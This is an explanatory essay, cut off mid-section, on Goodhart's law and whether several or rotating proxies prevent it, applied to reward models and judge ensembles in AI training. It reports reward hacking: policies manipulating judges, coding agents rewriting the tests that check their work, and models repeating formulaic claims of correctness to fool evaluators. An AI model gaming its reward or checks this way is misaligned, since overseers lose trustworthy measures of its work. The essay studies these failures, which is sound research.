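# Using Several Proxies, or Changing Them over Time, to Avoid Goodhart Failure

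## Goodhart's law and the two remedies

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure that stands in for a goal tends to stop tracking that goal once someone uses the measure to guide decisions. People who design targets usually respond by using several measures at once or by changing the measures over time.

Goodhart's law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who drew it from the experience of central banks. In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation began to set targets for the money supply. Goodhart recalls in his encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2015) that each country tended to pick the measure of money that had so far had the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property boom and bust could account for some of that, but the breakdowns seemed worst for the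 measures the authorities had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that an "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant this as a passing remark, based on limited evidence. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which hosted the conference, lists his paper there as the first reference to the law.

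The best-known version came later, in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Taken literally, this is too strong, since many targets do some good before they go wrong, and some never go badly wrong. It also leaves out Goodhart's more specific point, that the measures the banks chose broke down despite their good track records.

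Suppose a city wants its schools to educate children well. This is the *goal*, which is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone can measure it. The city judges each school half on reading scores and half on arithmetic scores. Each score is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that takes the goal's place. Each part of a good education, such as science, art, physical education or curiosity, is a *feature* of the goal. In *Building less-flawed metrics*, Manheim (2023) uses this example and points out that everything other than reading and arithmetic then counts for 0%, so a school under pressure has a reason to take hours away from art. *Goodhart failure* occurs when the scores keep rising while the children's education stalls or gets worse.

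*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, under which further optimisation of the proxy is useless for the goal, from a strong one, under which it does harm. The paper proves that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between proxy and goal, meaning how often the proxy is wrong by a very large amount. A proxy with frequent small errors can be safer to keep optimising than one that is nearly always right but occasionally very wrong.

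### Four ways a proxy fails

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms, which often occur together.

- Regressional: choosing the highest scores on an imperfect proxy also chooses the largest errors in its favour, as when a coach drafts a basketball team on height alone.
- Extremal: the proxy tracked the goal in ordinary conditions, and optimisation pushes into conditions where it no longer does, as when a storm exceeds the design limits of a wind gauge and the gauge reads too low.
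- Causal: someone raises the proxy by a route that does not pass through the goal, as when a teacher sees that pupils who ask questions learn more, starts giving marks for questions, and gets a great many pointless questions.
- Adversarial: people with aims of their own respond to the proxy in ways that break it, as when English hospitals with a target for emergency waiting times left patients queueing in ambulances.

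In the regressional kind, the proxy is M = G + X, where G is the goal and X is random error. Suppose G and X are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. A candidate who scores 20 points above average on M is then expected to be only 10 points above average on G, because half of the excess is error. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure. It is also the mildest of the four kinds. Unless the errors have the long tails that El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe, the goal still rises, but by less than the proxy, so by the definition above the result is more a disappointment than a Goodhart failure.

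A second proxy can plausibly reduce regressional error if its errors are at least partly independent of those in the existing proxy. A player who is tall and also does well on a coordination test is less likely to owe both results to luck. A second proxy can also help against extremal failure if it keeps working in conditions where the existing one fails. For example, a second wind gauge would help in a storm if it had a sturdier design, but not if it were a copy of the first.

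Using several proxies helps less against causal failure. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of two tests whose scores are correlated. If a teacher drills general test-taking skill, both scores rise, so the second score can't be used to detect the problem. A second proxy helps here only if the method used to raise one measure doesn't affect the other. An extra proxy makes gaming harder for adversaries, sometimes much harder, but it adds almost no difficulty for an agent who can corrupt all the measures with the same act. Manheim and Garrabrant develop their models for a single measure and remark in a footnote that multiple measures follow "similar dynamics", so their account does not exempt a set of proxies from Goodhart's law.

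In the hospital case, a second measure revealed a gap that the official figure did not show, though it did not stop the gaming. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) reports that official figures had 90% of patients seen within four hours, while only 69% of patients surveyed said they had been seen in that time.

### Several measures, or changing ones

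A *set of proxies* is several proxies that apply at the same time, whether or not anyone merges them into one score. *Rotation* means changing which proxies count, or how much each one counts, from one period to the next.

Doubts about using sets of measures are older than Goodhart's remark. In 1956 V. F. Ridgway published a paper in *Administrative Science Quarterly* that compared single, multiple and composite measures of performance and found problems with all three. Martin, an emeritus professor at the University of South Florida, summarises the paper's cases. In one, interviewers at a public employment office were judged only by how many interviews they held, so they rushed through them and placed very few applicants in jobs. In another, investigators at a law enforcement agency had a quota of eight cases a month. As the month ran out, they chose quick, easy cases and left urgent, difficult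 ones waiting.

Using multiple measures was already standard advice by then. The management writer Peter Drucker had proposed measuring eight areas in 1954, from market standing and profitability to public responsibility. Ridgway objected that such a list leaves each employee to judge whether a gain in one area is worth the resulting loss in another. People can also relieve the pressure to meet one measure by slackening on another.

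A composite measure, which weights the separate quantities and adds them up, settles those trade-offs in advance and so reduces the temptation to slacken. Ridgway gave the example of a composite used in the US Air Force, which led to tension, lower morale, antagonism between crews and distorted communication. He also described one that the American Institute of Management used to rank companies from outside, and reported no problems with it. One air force scheme is weak evidence against composites in general, and the contrast between the two cases suggests that the pressure on the crews contributed as much to the trouble as how the measure was calculated. Removing that pressure may not be enough, though. According to Psych Safety's *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements*, the most quoted point in Ridgway's paper is that people read even a measure meant purely for information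 as a definition of what matters in their job.

Whether to combine the measures into a single score is still disputed. Thomas and Uminsky recommend using many metrics and keeping them separate, because the purpose of having several is to give a fuller picture. They quote the management writer Andrew Likierman, who argued in 2009 that it is "a lot harder to game several of them at once". His example was the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and adopted seven criteria, including quality of work, integrity and mentoring. The example doesn't show that gaming fell. Because a bonus is one number, someone at the firm also still has to weigh the criteria against each other, explicitly or not.

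Manheim's list of strategies is wider, and he attaches a cost to nearly every item. Five of them bear on the two remedies.

| Strategy | How it works | Main drawback, according to Manheim |
|---|---|---|
| Diversification | Several measures cover different parts of the goal | The designer must work out how people could game each one |
| Aggregation | Several measures feed one score | The score can become incoherent, and a complex score motivates people less |
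| Secrecy | People do not know the measure while they work | They infer it over time, especially once rewards arrive |
| After-the-fact choice | The designer picks the measure, or its weights, when the work is done | It looks unfair, delays feedback and gives the chooser room for corruption |
| Randomisation | Chance settles part of the measure or its weights | Random weights fit the goal less well, and people may think them unfair |

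Diversification and aggregation are ways to build a set of proxies. Secrecy, after-the-fact choice and randomisation all keep people from knowing which proxy will count, and a designer who repeats them each period is in effect rotating proxies. Manheim says that a secret metric works best if the designer uses it once and then changes it, as schools do when they write new tests each year. He also observes that a new data source can delay gaming simply because it is new. He gives no general estimate of how long the delay lasts, which matters a great deal for rotation.

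He is more definite about sets of measures, warning that adding measures may be unwise if people can exploit all of them in the same way. For example, a school system that worries about narrow teaching might test every subject instead of just mathematics and reading. If pupils cheat on tests, the extra tests won't stop the cheating and will take up more class time. The benefit of using several measures therefore depends on how differently they fail, and the number of measures is a poor guide to that.

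### Features that nobody scores

Arguments about both remedies often run together three situations in which a feature of the goal goes unscored.

An *omitted feature* is one that could be measured but is in none of the proxies now in use. For example, the city could count hours of art teaching but has chosen not to. The obvious repair is to add proxies, and Manheim thinks that even a rudimentary measure is worth having. Hours are a poor measure of how good the art lessons are, but counting them eases the pressure to cancel the lessons.

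Sometimes a measure exists but costs too much to apply every time. Essay-grading software is an example. Thomas and Uminsky report that at least 22 US states use such software, and that it scores features like sentence length, vocabulary and spelling but cannot evaluate creativity. Computer-generated gibberish full of sophisticated words does well on it. An experienced human reader can judge creativity, at least roughly, but hiring one to read every essay is too expensive. A state could instead send a random sample of essays to human graders, or use human graders in some years and not others. Rotating in an expensive measure this way can cover a feature that a fixed set of cheap measures omits.

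The remaining case is an *unmeasurable feature*, one that no available proxy responds to, now or later. Manheim lists pupils' later satisfaction with life, intellectual curiosity and the making of informed citizens among the aims of schooling. Some of these outcomes appear decades after the school is graded, and their link to anything measurable at the time is poorly understood. Neither remedy addresses an unmeasurable feature directly, because a designer can only add or rotate measures that exist. A new instrument can make the feature measurable, but until then effort tends to go elsewhere. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) cites a proof by Wang and Huang that an agent which optimises a finite set of scores must under-invest in the qualities those scores leave out.

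### Training an AI model on a reward

AI developers face the same problem in a form they can measure closely. The model being trained is the *policy*, a rule for choosing an output, such as an answer, for each input. In *reinforcement learning*, each output receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts the policy to make high-reward outputs more likely. Developers once wrote reward functions by hand. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, a learned model of people's preferences replaces the handwritten function. People compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Its score then serves as the reward. Developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the model it started as. Rewards also commonly come from a *judge*, which is a language model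 that grades another model's output, or from an automatic check, such as a set of tests for a computer program.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe each of these proxies as a lossy compression of what people want. Each reduces many features to one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument can receive the same score. Early in training, a higher reward usually means better answers. Later, the policy produces kinds of output that were rare in the data used to build the reward, and for these the score can rise while quality falls. Researchers call Goodhart failure in a trained AI system *reward hacking*.

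The four mechanisms also apply to language model training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example of the causal mechanism: informative answers tend to be longer, so the reward model learns to favour length, and the policy learns to write longer answers that are no better. The researchers did not expect to see the adversarial mechanism in their experiments because their models were too weak for it. Models are now capable enough, and Wang and colleagues' April 2026 survey includes policies that manipulate the judge and coding agents that rewrite the tests meant to check their work.

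*Better Call Reward* (October 2026) trained a model on a reward that responded to the surface features of legal writing. The model's answers grew longer, used more citations and jargon, and stopped committing to a conclusion. On 84 held-out examples, the proxy score rose but accuracy did not. The paper also proves that never committing is the best policy under any such reward that carries no penalty for abstaining. Whether an answer commits is fairly easy to detect, so one more proxy could have covered this omitted feature. However, a penalty for abstaining would not by itself make the conclusions correct, and a model that has to commit may simply learn to guess.

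## Averaging several proxies for the same goal

The simplest set of proxies is several measures of the same thing, such as three examiners' marks for one essay. (Proxies for different qualities, such as accuracy and brevity, raise separate problems.) In AI training, the set is often an *ensemble*, a group of reward models or judges that score the same output. The designer optimises the average score, hoping that the errors will cancel. Whether they do depends mostly on how strongly they are correlated.

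### How correlation limits the gain

Write each proxy as the goal plus an error, so that proxy number i is Mᵢ = G + Xᵢ. Suppose that each error has mean 0 and variance 1, that no error depends on the goal, and that any two errors have correlation r. Averaging n proxies leaves the goal as it is and averages the errors. The variance of the average error is the sum of all the variances and covariances of the n errors, divided by n². That sum contains n variances, each equal to 1, and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to r. So

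variance of the average error = [n + n(n − 1)r] / n² = r + (1 − r)/n.

The second term shrinks towards zero as the designer adds proxies. The first term, r, stays the same however many there are.

Suppose also that the goal has variance 1 and that the goal and the errors are normally distributed. For each extra point of score, the expected goal then rises by the goal's share of the score's variance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* derives this result for a single reward model. With one proxy, the share is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, as in the earlier example of the candidate who scores 20 points above average. With four proxies whose errors are independent, the error variance falls to 0.25 and the share rises to 0.8. If the four errors have a correlation of 0.5, the error variance is 0.625 and the share is 0.615.

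| Proxies in the average | Expected goal per point of score, r = 0 | Expected goal per point of score, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.571 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.615 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.645 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.664 |
| Limit as n grows | 1.000 | 0.667 |

When averaged, n proxies with correlation r work as well as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. This effective number never exceeds 1/r, so with r = 0.5, no number of proxies does better than two independent ones. Survey statisticians have used the formula since the 1960s. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) applies it to language models that act as judges.

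All this assumes that the proxies are equally good. Suppose instead that one proxy has an error variance of 0.25 and a second, independent one has an error variance of 1. Their plain average has an error variance of about 0.31, which is worse than using the first proxy alone. Weights of 80% and 20% would reduce the variance to 0.2, but to find those weights the designer has to know how large each proxy's errors are. That requires a trustworthy measure of the goal on at least a sample of cases.

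### Errors that every proxy shares

We can split each error into a part c that all the proxies share and a part u that is specific to one proxy. If these parts are independent, averaging n proxies leaves c unchanged and divides the variance of u by n. The correlation r is then the fraction of the total error variance that comes from c. For example, a tendency to overrate long answers belongs to c if every reward model has it, while a quirk that one model picked up from the random order of its training data belongs to u.

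Disagreement between proxies does not reliably show whether their average is wrong. Afrin and Shihab prove that, once the scores are on a common scale, disagreement depends only on u. The average can therefore be trustworthy even when the proxies disagree a lot, or wrong when they agree closely because they share an error. They also prove that nobody can detect the shared error from the proxies' scores alone. For example, if four judges each give long answers one point too many, their scores look exactly as they would if long answers really were one point better.

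Telling these cases apart requires information from outside the set, such as a human check or an exact test. If the outside measure is noisy, its random errors affect the comparison with every judge, so they look like an error the judges share. A designer who treats one strong judge as the truth is therefore likely to overestimate r. Afrin and Shihab show that comparing the judges with two outside measures removes this distortion, as long as the two measures' errors are unrelated to each other and to the judges' errors.

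### Searching through many answers

The table above describes the average case, but optimisation selects extreme ones. In best-of-n sampling, perhaps the simplest way to optimise a language model's output, the policy writes many answers to one question and returns the one with the highest score. Afrin and Shihab show that, for normal errors and K candidate answers, the average score overstates the chosen answer's quality by at most √(2v ln K) in expectation, plus any constant offset in the scores. Here v is the variance of the average error.

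With one proxy and 10 candidates, the limit is about 2.1 points. Averaging four independent proxies keeps the same limit with 10,000 candidates, because it cuts the error variance to a quarter, which offsets a fourfold increase in ln K. If the four errors have a correlation of 0.5, the designer can search only about 40 candidates before reaching that limit, and an unlimited number of such proxies would raise the number of candidates to only 100.

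These figures compare upper bounds, so the actual overstatement may be smaller. They also depend on the errors keeping the same distribution throughout the search. Afrin and Shihab extend the result to searches that adapt to earlier scores, but only if the errors stay equally well behaved given everything the search has already found. Reinforcement learning may well break that condition, because it steers the policy towards whatever has scored well so far, including answers that scored well by mistake.

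### Heavy-tailed errors

Averaging protects much less if a proxy is occasionally wrong by a huge amount. El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider a single proxy whose errors follow a power law, meaning that very large errors become rare only slowly. They estimate that such a proxy, with a correlation of 0.9 to the goal, can become counterproductive once the designer selects more strictly than the top 49%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

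Suppose that each of five independent proxies overrates an answer by more than x points with probability 1/x³ when x is large. One proxy then overrates by more than 10 points about once in 1,000 answers. A single error above 50 points is enough to make the average of all five do the same, and that happens about once in 25,000 answers. Averaging makes such large errors rarer, but the probability that the average overrates by more than x points still falls only as 1/x³, and a search through 100,000 answers will probably find a few that the average overrates by more than 10 points. If the errors were normally distributed, several proxies would usually have to err in the same direction at once, and the probability would fall much faster.

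The median is harder to move than the mean. It is too high by more than 10 points only when at least three of the five proxies overrate the same answer by that much, which happens about once in 100 million answers. But the median is less precise in ordinary conditions. In a large set of proxies with independent normal errors, it has about 57% more error variance than the mean. The median can also lose correct information that only a minority of proxies provide. If only one proxy in five detects that an answer cites a fabricated source, its low score pulls down the mean but hardly affects the median. An error that most of the proxies share moves both the median and the mean.

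The arithmetic for independent errors is certain, but how far it carries over to real proxies is a conjecture. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove their theorems for one proxy at a time. Combining measures appears only in their list of research directions, where they point out that an average is as heavy-tailed as its heaviest-tailed member. They suggest that robust statistics, the field that studies estimators like the median, could offer protection against the strong, harmful form of Goodhart's law. (They add that picking one measure at random may work much like averaging.)

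Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, also leave combining metrics to future work. Their theorems concern a single proxy whose error may depend on the goal. They prove a "benign" Goodhart's law for cases where the goal and error are both normally distributed and the goal has the larger variance. Among the highest scorers, the correlation between proxy and goal then approaches zero, but the goal keeps rising. An average of four independent proxies with normal errors fits this case, and the paper's formula gives the same 0.8 points of goal per point of score as the table above.

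They also construct an example with heavy-tailed error in which the largest errors occur mainly where the goal's value is low. In this example, the goal's value falls to its minimum as the score rises, and it falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. So the weight of the tail alone does not determine how much harm optimisation does. A median of several proxies could still fail badly if the errors of all the proxies are largest where the goal's value is lowest.

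### Experiments with reward-model ensembles

AI researchers can test these ideas by optimising a language model against several reward models at once. Many use the experimental design from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements are expensive, so the OpenAI team replaced them with those of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The team used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised a language model against one proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

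The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. The team measured optimisation by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which reflects how far the policy's answers have moved from those of the starting model. Under best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed the curve d(α − βd), where α and β depend on the proxy. This curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, the curve was d(α − β log d). The team chose the best-of-n formula from runs with up to 1,000 answers per question, and the formula then held for runs with up to 60,000.

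Independent normal errors can't produce such a fall. The researchers attribute it mainly to extremal failure, which occurs here on answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For an ensemble, then, the r that matters is the correlation between errors on those unfamiliar answers. A designer who measures r on ordinary answers may get quite a different number.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used the same design with an ensemble of five proxy reward models. They trained all five on identical data and changed only the random seed, which sets the order of the data and some of the starting values. In half of their comparisons, they mislabelled 25% of the pairs to imitate disagreement between human annotators. They combined the five scores in three ways: the mean, the lowest score ("worst-case optimisation"), and the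 mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance among the scores ("uncertainty-weighted optimisation").

The rules differ most when one reward model gives a score far from the others. In an invented example, five reward models give answer A scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and all five give answer B a 2.5.

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3 | 2.5 | A |
| Median | 2 | 2.5 | B |
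| Lowest score | 2 | 2.5 | B |
| Mean minus half the variance | 1 | 2.5 | B |

The experimental results largely matched the example. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per question, the gold score did not decline under the lowest-score rule or the variance penalty, but it did decline under the mean when the labels were noisy. All three rules still beat the average single reward model, by up to about 30% in final gold score with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Going from three members to four helped noticeably, but adding a fifth helped little.

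Reinforcement learning was a harder test. The two cautious rules reduced the decline, but Coste and colleagues had to add a small KL penalty (the usual penalty on distance from the starting model) to prevent it altogether. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which significantly reduced quality. The mean evidently failed because the policy found answers that only some of the reward models overrated. With noisy labels, the variance among the five scores grew about 2.5 times during training on the mean, but by only about 20% during training with the variance penalty.

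An ensemble can catch that kind of error. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) studied errors that an ensemble can't catch, using preference labels from people instead of a gold model. They pretrained T5, a language model design from Google, from scratch five times with different seeds. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of general text.) They then fine-tuned each of the five models on preference data with five further seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

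The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on data like their training data, but they differed much more on the answers that optimisation favours. When two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time.

One task was to summarise Reddit posts. Summaries selected by a single reward model beat the starting policy's summaries in 85.3% of comparisons, as judged by a larger reward model. The win rate was 87.3% with an ensemble of five reward models that had different fine-tuning seeds, and 90% with an ensemble of five that had different pretraining seeds. The pretraining ensemble lost about a third fewer comparisons than the single model, and more than half of that improvement came from using different pretraining runs.

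Eisenstein and colleagues also compared ways of combining the scores, including the median. The differences were small, and the mean was usually the best or close to it. This is some evidence that a median has little advantage over a mean when the members are this similar, although the experiment did not test for heavy tails.

Even the ensembles with different pretraining ended up with the same faults as their members:

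- A policy trained to be a helpful assistant came to write about half of its answers as lists. In the human preference data, only about 8% of answers had that format.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied about twice as much text from the post.
- When the reward was for factual accuracy, news summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which gives a summary fewer chances to be wrong.

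In the preference data, people slightly prefer longer summaries. The reward models all learned this preference and extended it to lengths far beyond any in that data. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that the members of an ensemble tend to disagree about borderline cases, where their uncertainty is useful, but may all extrapolate in the same way far from the training data. When they do, a variance penalty doesn't help because the variance is low.

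Shared errors affected the evaluation too. Using PaLM 2, a language model not trained on the preference data, as the evaluator exposed more reward hacking than using the larger T5 reward model, which was trained on the same data as the ensemble.

### Larger and more varied ensembles

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) has since proved that, as an ensemble grows, the true quality of a policy trained on its average reward converges to that of a policy trained on the typical reward model that the training procedure produces. With n reward models, the rate of convergence is 1/√n. The proof assumes that the reward models are independent draws from one training procedure, that their scores are bounded, and that training finds the best possible policy for the average reward, given a KL penalty. If the procedure is unbiased, the policy's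 quality converges to that of the ideal policy, but if every reward model inherits the same bias, it converges to that of a policy trained on that bias.

Because the gap shrinks at a rate of 1/√n, halving what remains takes about four times as many reward models. The constant multiplying this rate can also be very large when the KL penalty is weak. For scores between −1 and 1 and a penalty weight of 0.1, the theorem's worst-case constant is about 5 billion, so its bound is too loose to be useful for an ensemble of practical size. The theorem explains the pattern in the earlier experiments well, but Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran no ensemble experiments.

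An ensemble can also combine different model families, meaning models from different developers. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, did this with grade-school arithmetic problems, where the true answer is easy to check. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, without showing it the correct answers. An evaluator read each solution and answered "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". With the model as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to above 90%, almost exactly as it did when the reward came from the true answers.

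With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic, repeating the final answer many times or declaring that "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Rentschler and Roberts suspect the cause is acquiescence bias, a tendency to agree with whatever claim a question contains.

They then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the model itself and fixed versions of Llama, SmolLM3 and Mistral-Nemo. The reward became smoother, but the late collapse still happened. The policy had again found templates that most of the evaluators endorsed even though the solutions were wrong.

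An unusually high score from one evaluator can't explain this result. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so no single evaluator can raise the average by much, but a confident "No" from one lowers it sharply. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the average reward is the same as if all four had given it about 0.31. The policy could only score as highly as it did by getting nearly all of the evaluators to give "Yes" a high probability. These were small models, and stronger evaluators may be harder to fool, but the experiment shows that four model families can share a weakness that training can find.

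Researchers have also recently tried to get the benefit of an ensemble from a single reward model. Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, copy parts of one network into eight "experts", train them on preference data and merge them back into one model, which takes no more compute to run than an ordinary reward model. In reinforcement learning, versions with enough active experts generally earned higher gold scores than four-seed ensembles that used the mean score, the lowest score or a variance penalty. UMM-RM's gold score still declined somewhat after its peak.

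But the comparison has weaknesses. All the reward models were poor. On one preference test, the ordinary reward model chose the better answer only 44.6% of the time, which is below chance. The mean ensemble scored 55.0% and the best merged model 57.6%. Fu and Xue also trained their gold model on the same preference data as the proxies, so it may share some of their errors, as the T5 evaluator did.

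### What makes errors independent

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how correlated errors are between models from different developers, using nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By the formula for the effective number, the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could never raise that above about 2.6.

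All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with an expected fewer than one if the judges were independent. Their majority vote was correct 72% of the time, while Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. The best single judge reached 71.8%, and on two other datasets the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Weighting judges by accuracy and another standard method of combining votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

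Kohli found that changing the prompts, changing the randomness in the judges' answers, or having the judges reason step by step did little to make a panel's judges more independent. *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labelling products for online shops, compares 21 judge configurations and reports an average error correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. If those correlations held for panels of any size, a panel would be worth at most about 1.9 independent judges if drawn from one family and 2.9 if drawn from different families. The 21 configurations together were worth about 2.6. This panel still outperformed each of its members, so averaging can help even when the effective number of judges is low.

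A new model family therefore adds more than a new prompt for a model already on the panel. In the T5 experiments, a new pretraining run likewise added more than a new fine-tuning seed. None of these studies directly compares pretraining seeds with model families. Families differ in design and data as well as in seed, so they should be at least as independent as pretraining seeds. But their correlation of 0.34 to 0.39 is still high, probably because developers train on much of the same text with similar methods.

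Training the members on different preference data should help too, but splitting a dataset between them leaves each with fewer examples. Coste and colleagues gave every reward model all the data because less data made them less accurate. Separate preference data may also not be enough. In 2022, Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate preference data but built both on models with the same pretraining data. Eisenstein and colleagues argue that this limited the pair's diversity and may have hidden some of the reward hacking.

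The most independent information in these experiments came from outside the language models. Rentschler and Roberts returned to a single evaluator and gave it the true answers to some of the training problems. With answers to 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable through the long training that had previously ended in collapse. With answers to 1%, accuracy declined only slightly, a far better result than adding three more evaluators had produced.

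## Why features outside every proxy lose out

In the last section, each proxy was an imperfect measure of the whole goal. A proxy can also measure some features of the goal accurately and others not at all. For example, averaging more of the city's reading and arithmetic scores still doesn't measure art, and rewarding those scores takes hours away from it. Economists developed a theory of this problem in the early 1990s to explain how firms pay their employees, and AI researchers have since applied it to reward functions.

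### When tasks compete for effort

The standard model comes from Holmström and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). A *principal*, such as an employer, pays an *agent*, such as an employee, who divides effort among several tasks. The paper's opening example is a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents argued that a fixed wage would be better, because teachers paid by test scores would spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills, which the tests did not measure.

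Both effects can occur in the model, and the balance between them depends on how the tasks interact. Let t₁ be the teacher's effort on basic skills, which the tests measure, and t₂ the effort on higher-order thinking, which they don't. The teacher receives a fixed wage plus α for each unit of test score. Holmström and Milgrom assume that teachers enjoy their work up to a point, so they do some of the unmeasured task for no extra pay. If the score has no noise, the best reward rate is

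α = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂.

B₁ and B₂ are what slightly more effort on each task is worth to the school. C₁₂ is how much harder extra effort on one task becomes as the teacher does more of the other. C₂₂ is how much harder extra effort on the unmeasured task becomes as the teacher does more of it. If the tasks don't interact, C₁₂ is zero and the school should pay B₁, the full value of extra effort on basic skills. If they compete for time, C₁₂ is positive and the school should pay less. If work on one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the school should pay more. When the score is noisy and the teacher dislikes risk, the best pay rate is closer to zero.

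Suppose a unit of effort on either task is worth 1 to the school, and the teacher's cost is ½t₁² + ½t₂² + ½t₁t₂ − t₁ − t₂. The third term makes the tasks compete, and the last two represent the teacher's enjoyment of the work. The formula then gives a best rate of 0.5.

| Reward rate for basic skills | Effort on basic skills | Effort on higher-order thinking | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
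| 0 (fixed wage) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.17 |
| 1 (full value) | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Ideal effort on both tasks | 1.33 | 1.33 | 2.67 |

Paying the full value of basic skills is no better here than paying a fixed wage, because the teacher then stops teaching higher-order thinking. The half rate is better than both, but it achieves only a quarter of the possible gain over the fixed wage.

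A fixed wage is best when tasks compete fully for a worker's effort and the unmeasured task is essential. Holmström and Milgrom's example is a building contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. If the contractor finds an hour on either task equally burdensome, even a small reward for punctuality draws all the effort to it. If the job is also worthless without some attention to detail, the reward makes it worthless. Under a fixed wage, the contractor doesn't mind how to divide the time and is willing to follow the homeowner's instructions. This holds even if the contractor is indifferent to risk.

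Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2018), describes two ways to encourage a task that is hard to measure. The principal can reward performance on whatever poor measure exists, or can lower the reward for competing tasks. The principal can lower those rewards even when a feature can't be measured at all and another proxy wouldn't help. A firm can also split the job, so that one employee does the easily measured tasks for high commissions and another does the rest for a fixed wage. In a school, this would mean that the teachers responsible for social skills are not judged on test results.

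According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), a lay summary of that year's prize-winning work in economics, the model changed how economists think about pay and job design. It also fits some facts about how firms pay. Holmström and Milgrom cite research on makers of electronic components, in which the difficulty of measuring an individual's sales was the best predictor that a firm would use its own sales staff instead of independent representatives. They also report that fast-food franchise holders pay royalties of at most 10% of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically receive no explicit incentive. These are correlations, and firms may have other reasons for paying fixed wages, but a single-task theory does not easily explain why incentive pay is so rare.

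Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, apply this lesson to AI. A developer can easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly, but has no reliable way to reward it for making room for other drivers. A deliberately weak reward for speed may therefore produce better driving overall. They add that developers may sometimes be right to leave an easily measured outcome out of the reward entirely.

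That advice depends on what the system does when it isn't rewarded. The teacher in the model teaches some higher-order thinking even with no reward for it. A pretrained language model may similarly have useful habits that a weak reward would leave intact, but a policy trained from scratch has no such habits.

### Which kinds of effort a set of measures can reward

A second line of work covers any number of measures. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes a performance measure by how far it distorts effort and how much risk it puts on the agent. The accounting researchers Feltham and Xie had analysed sets of measures in 1994, and *Performance Measure Congruity and the Balanced Scorecard* (Budde, 2007) sets out the result for an agent who is indifferent to risk.

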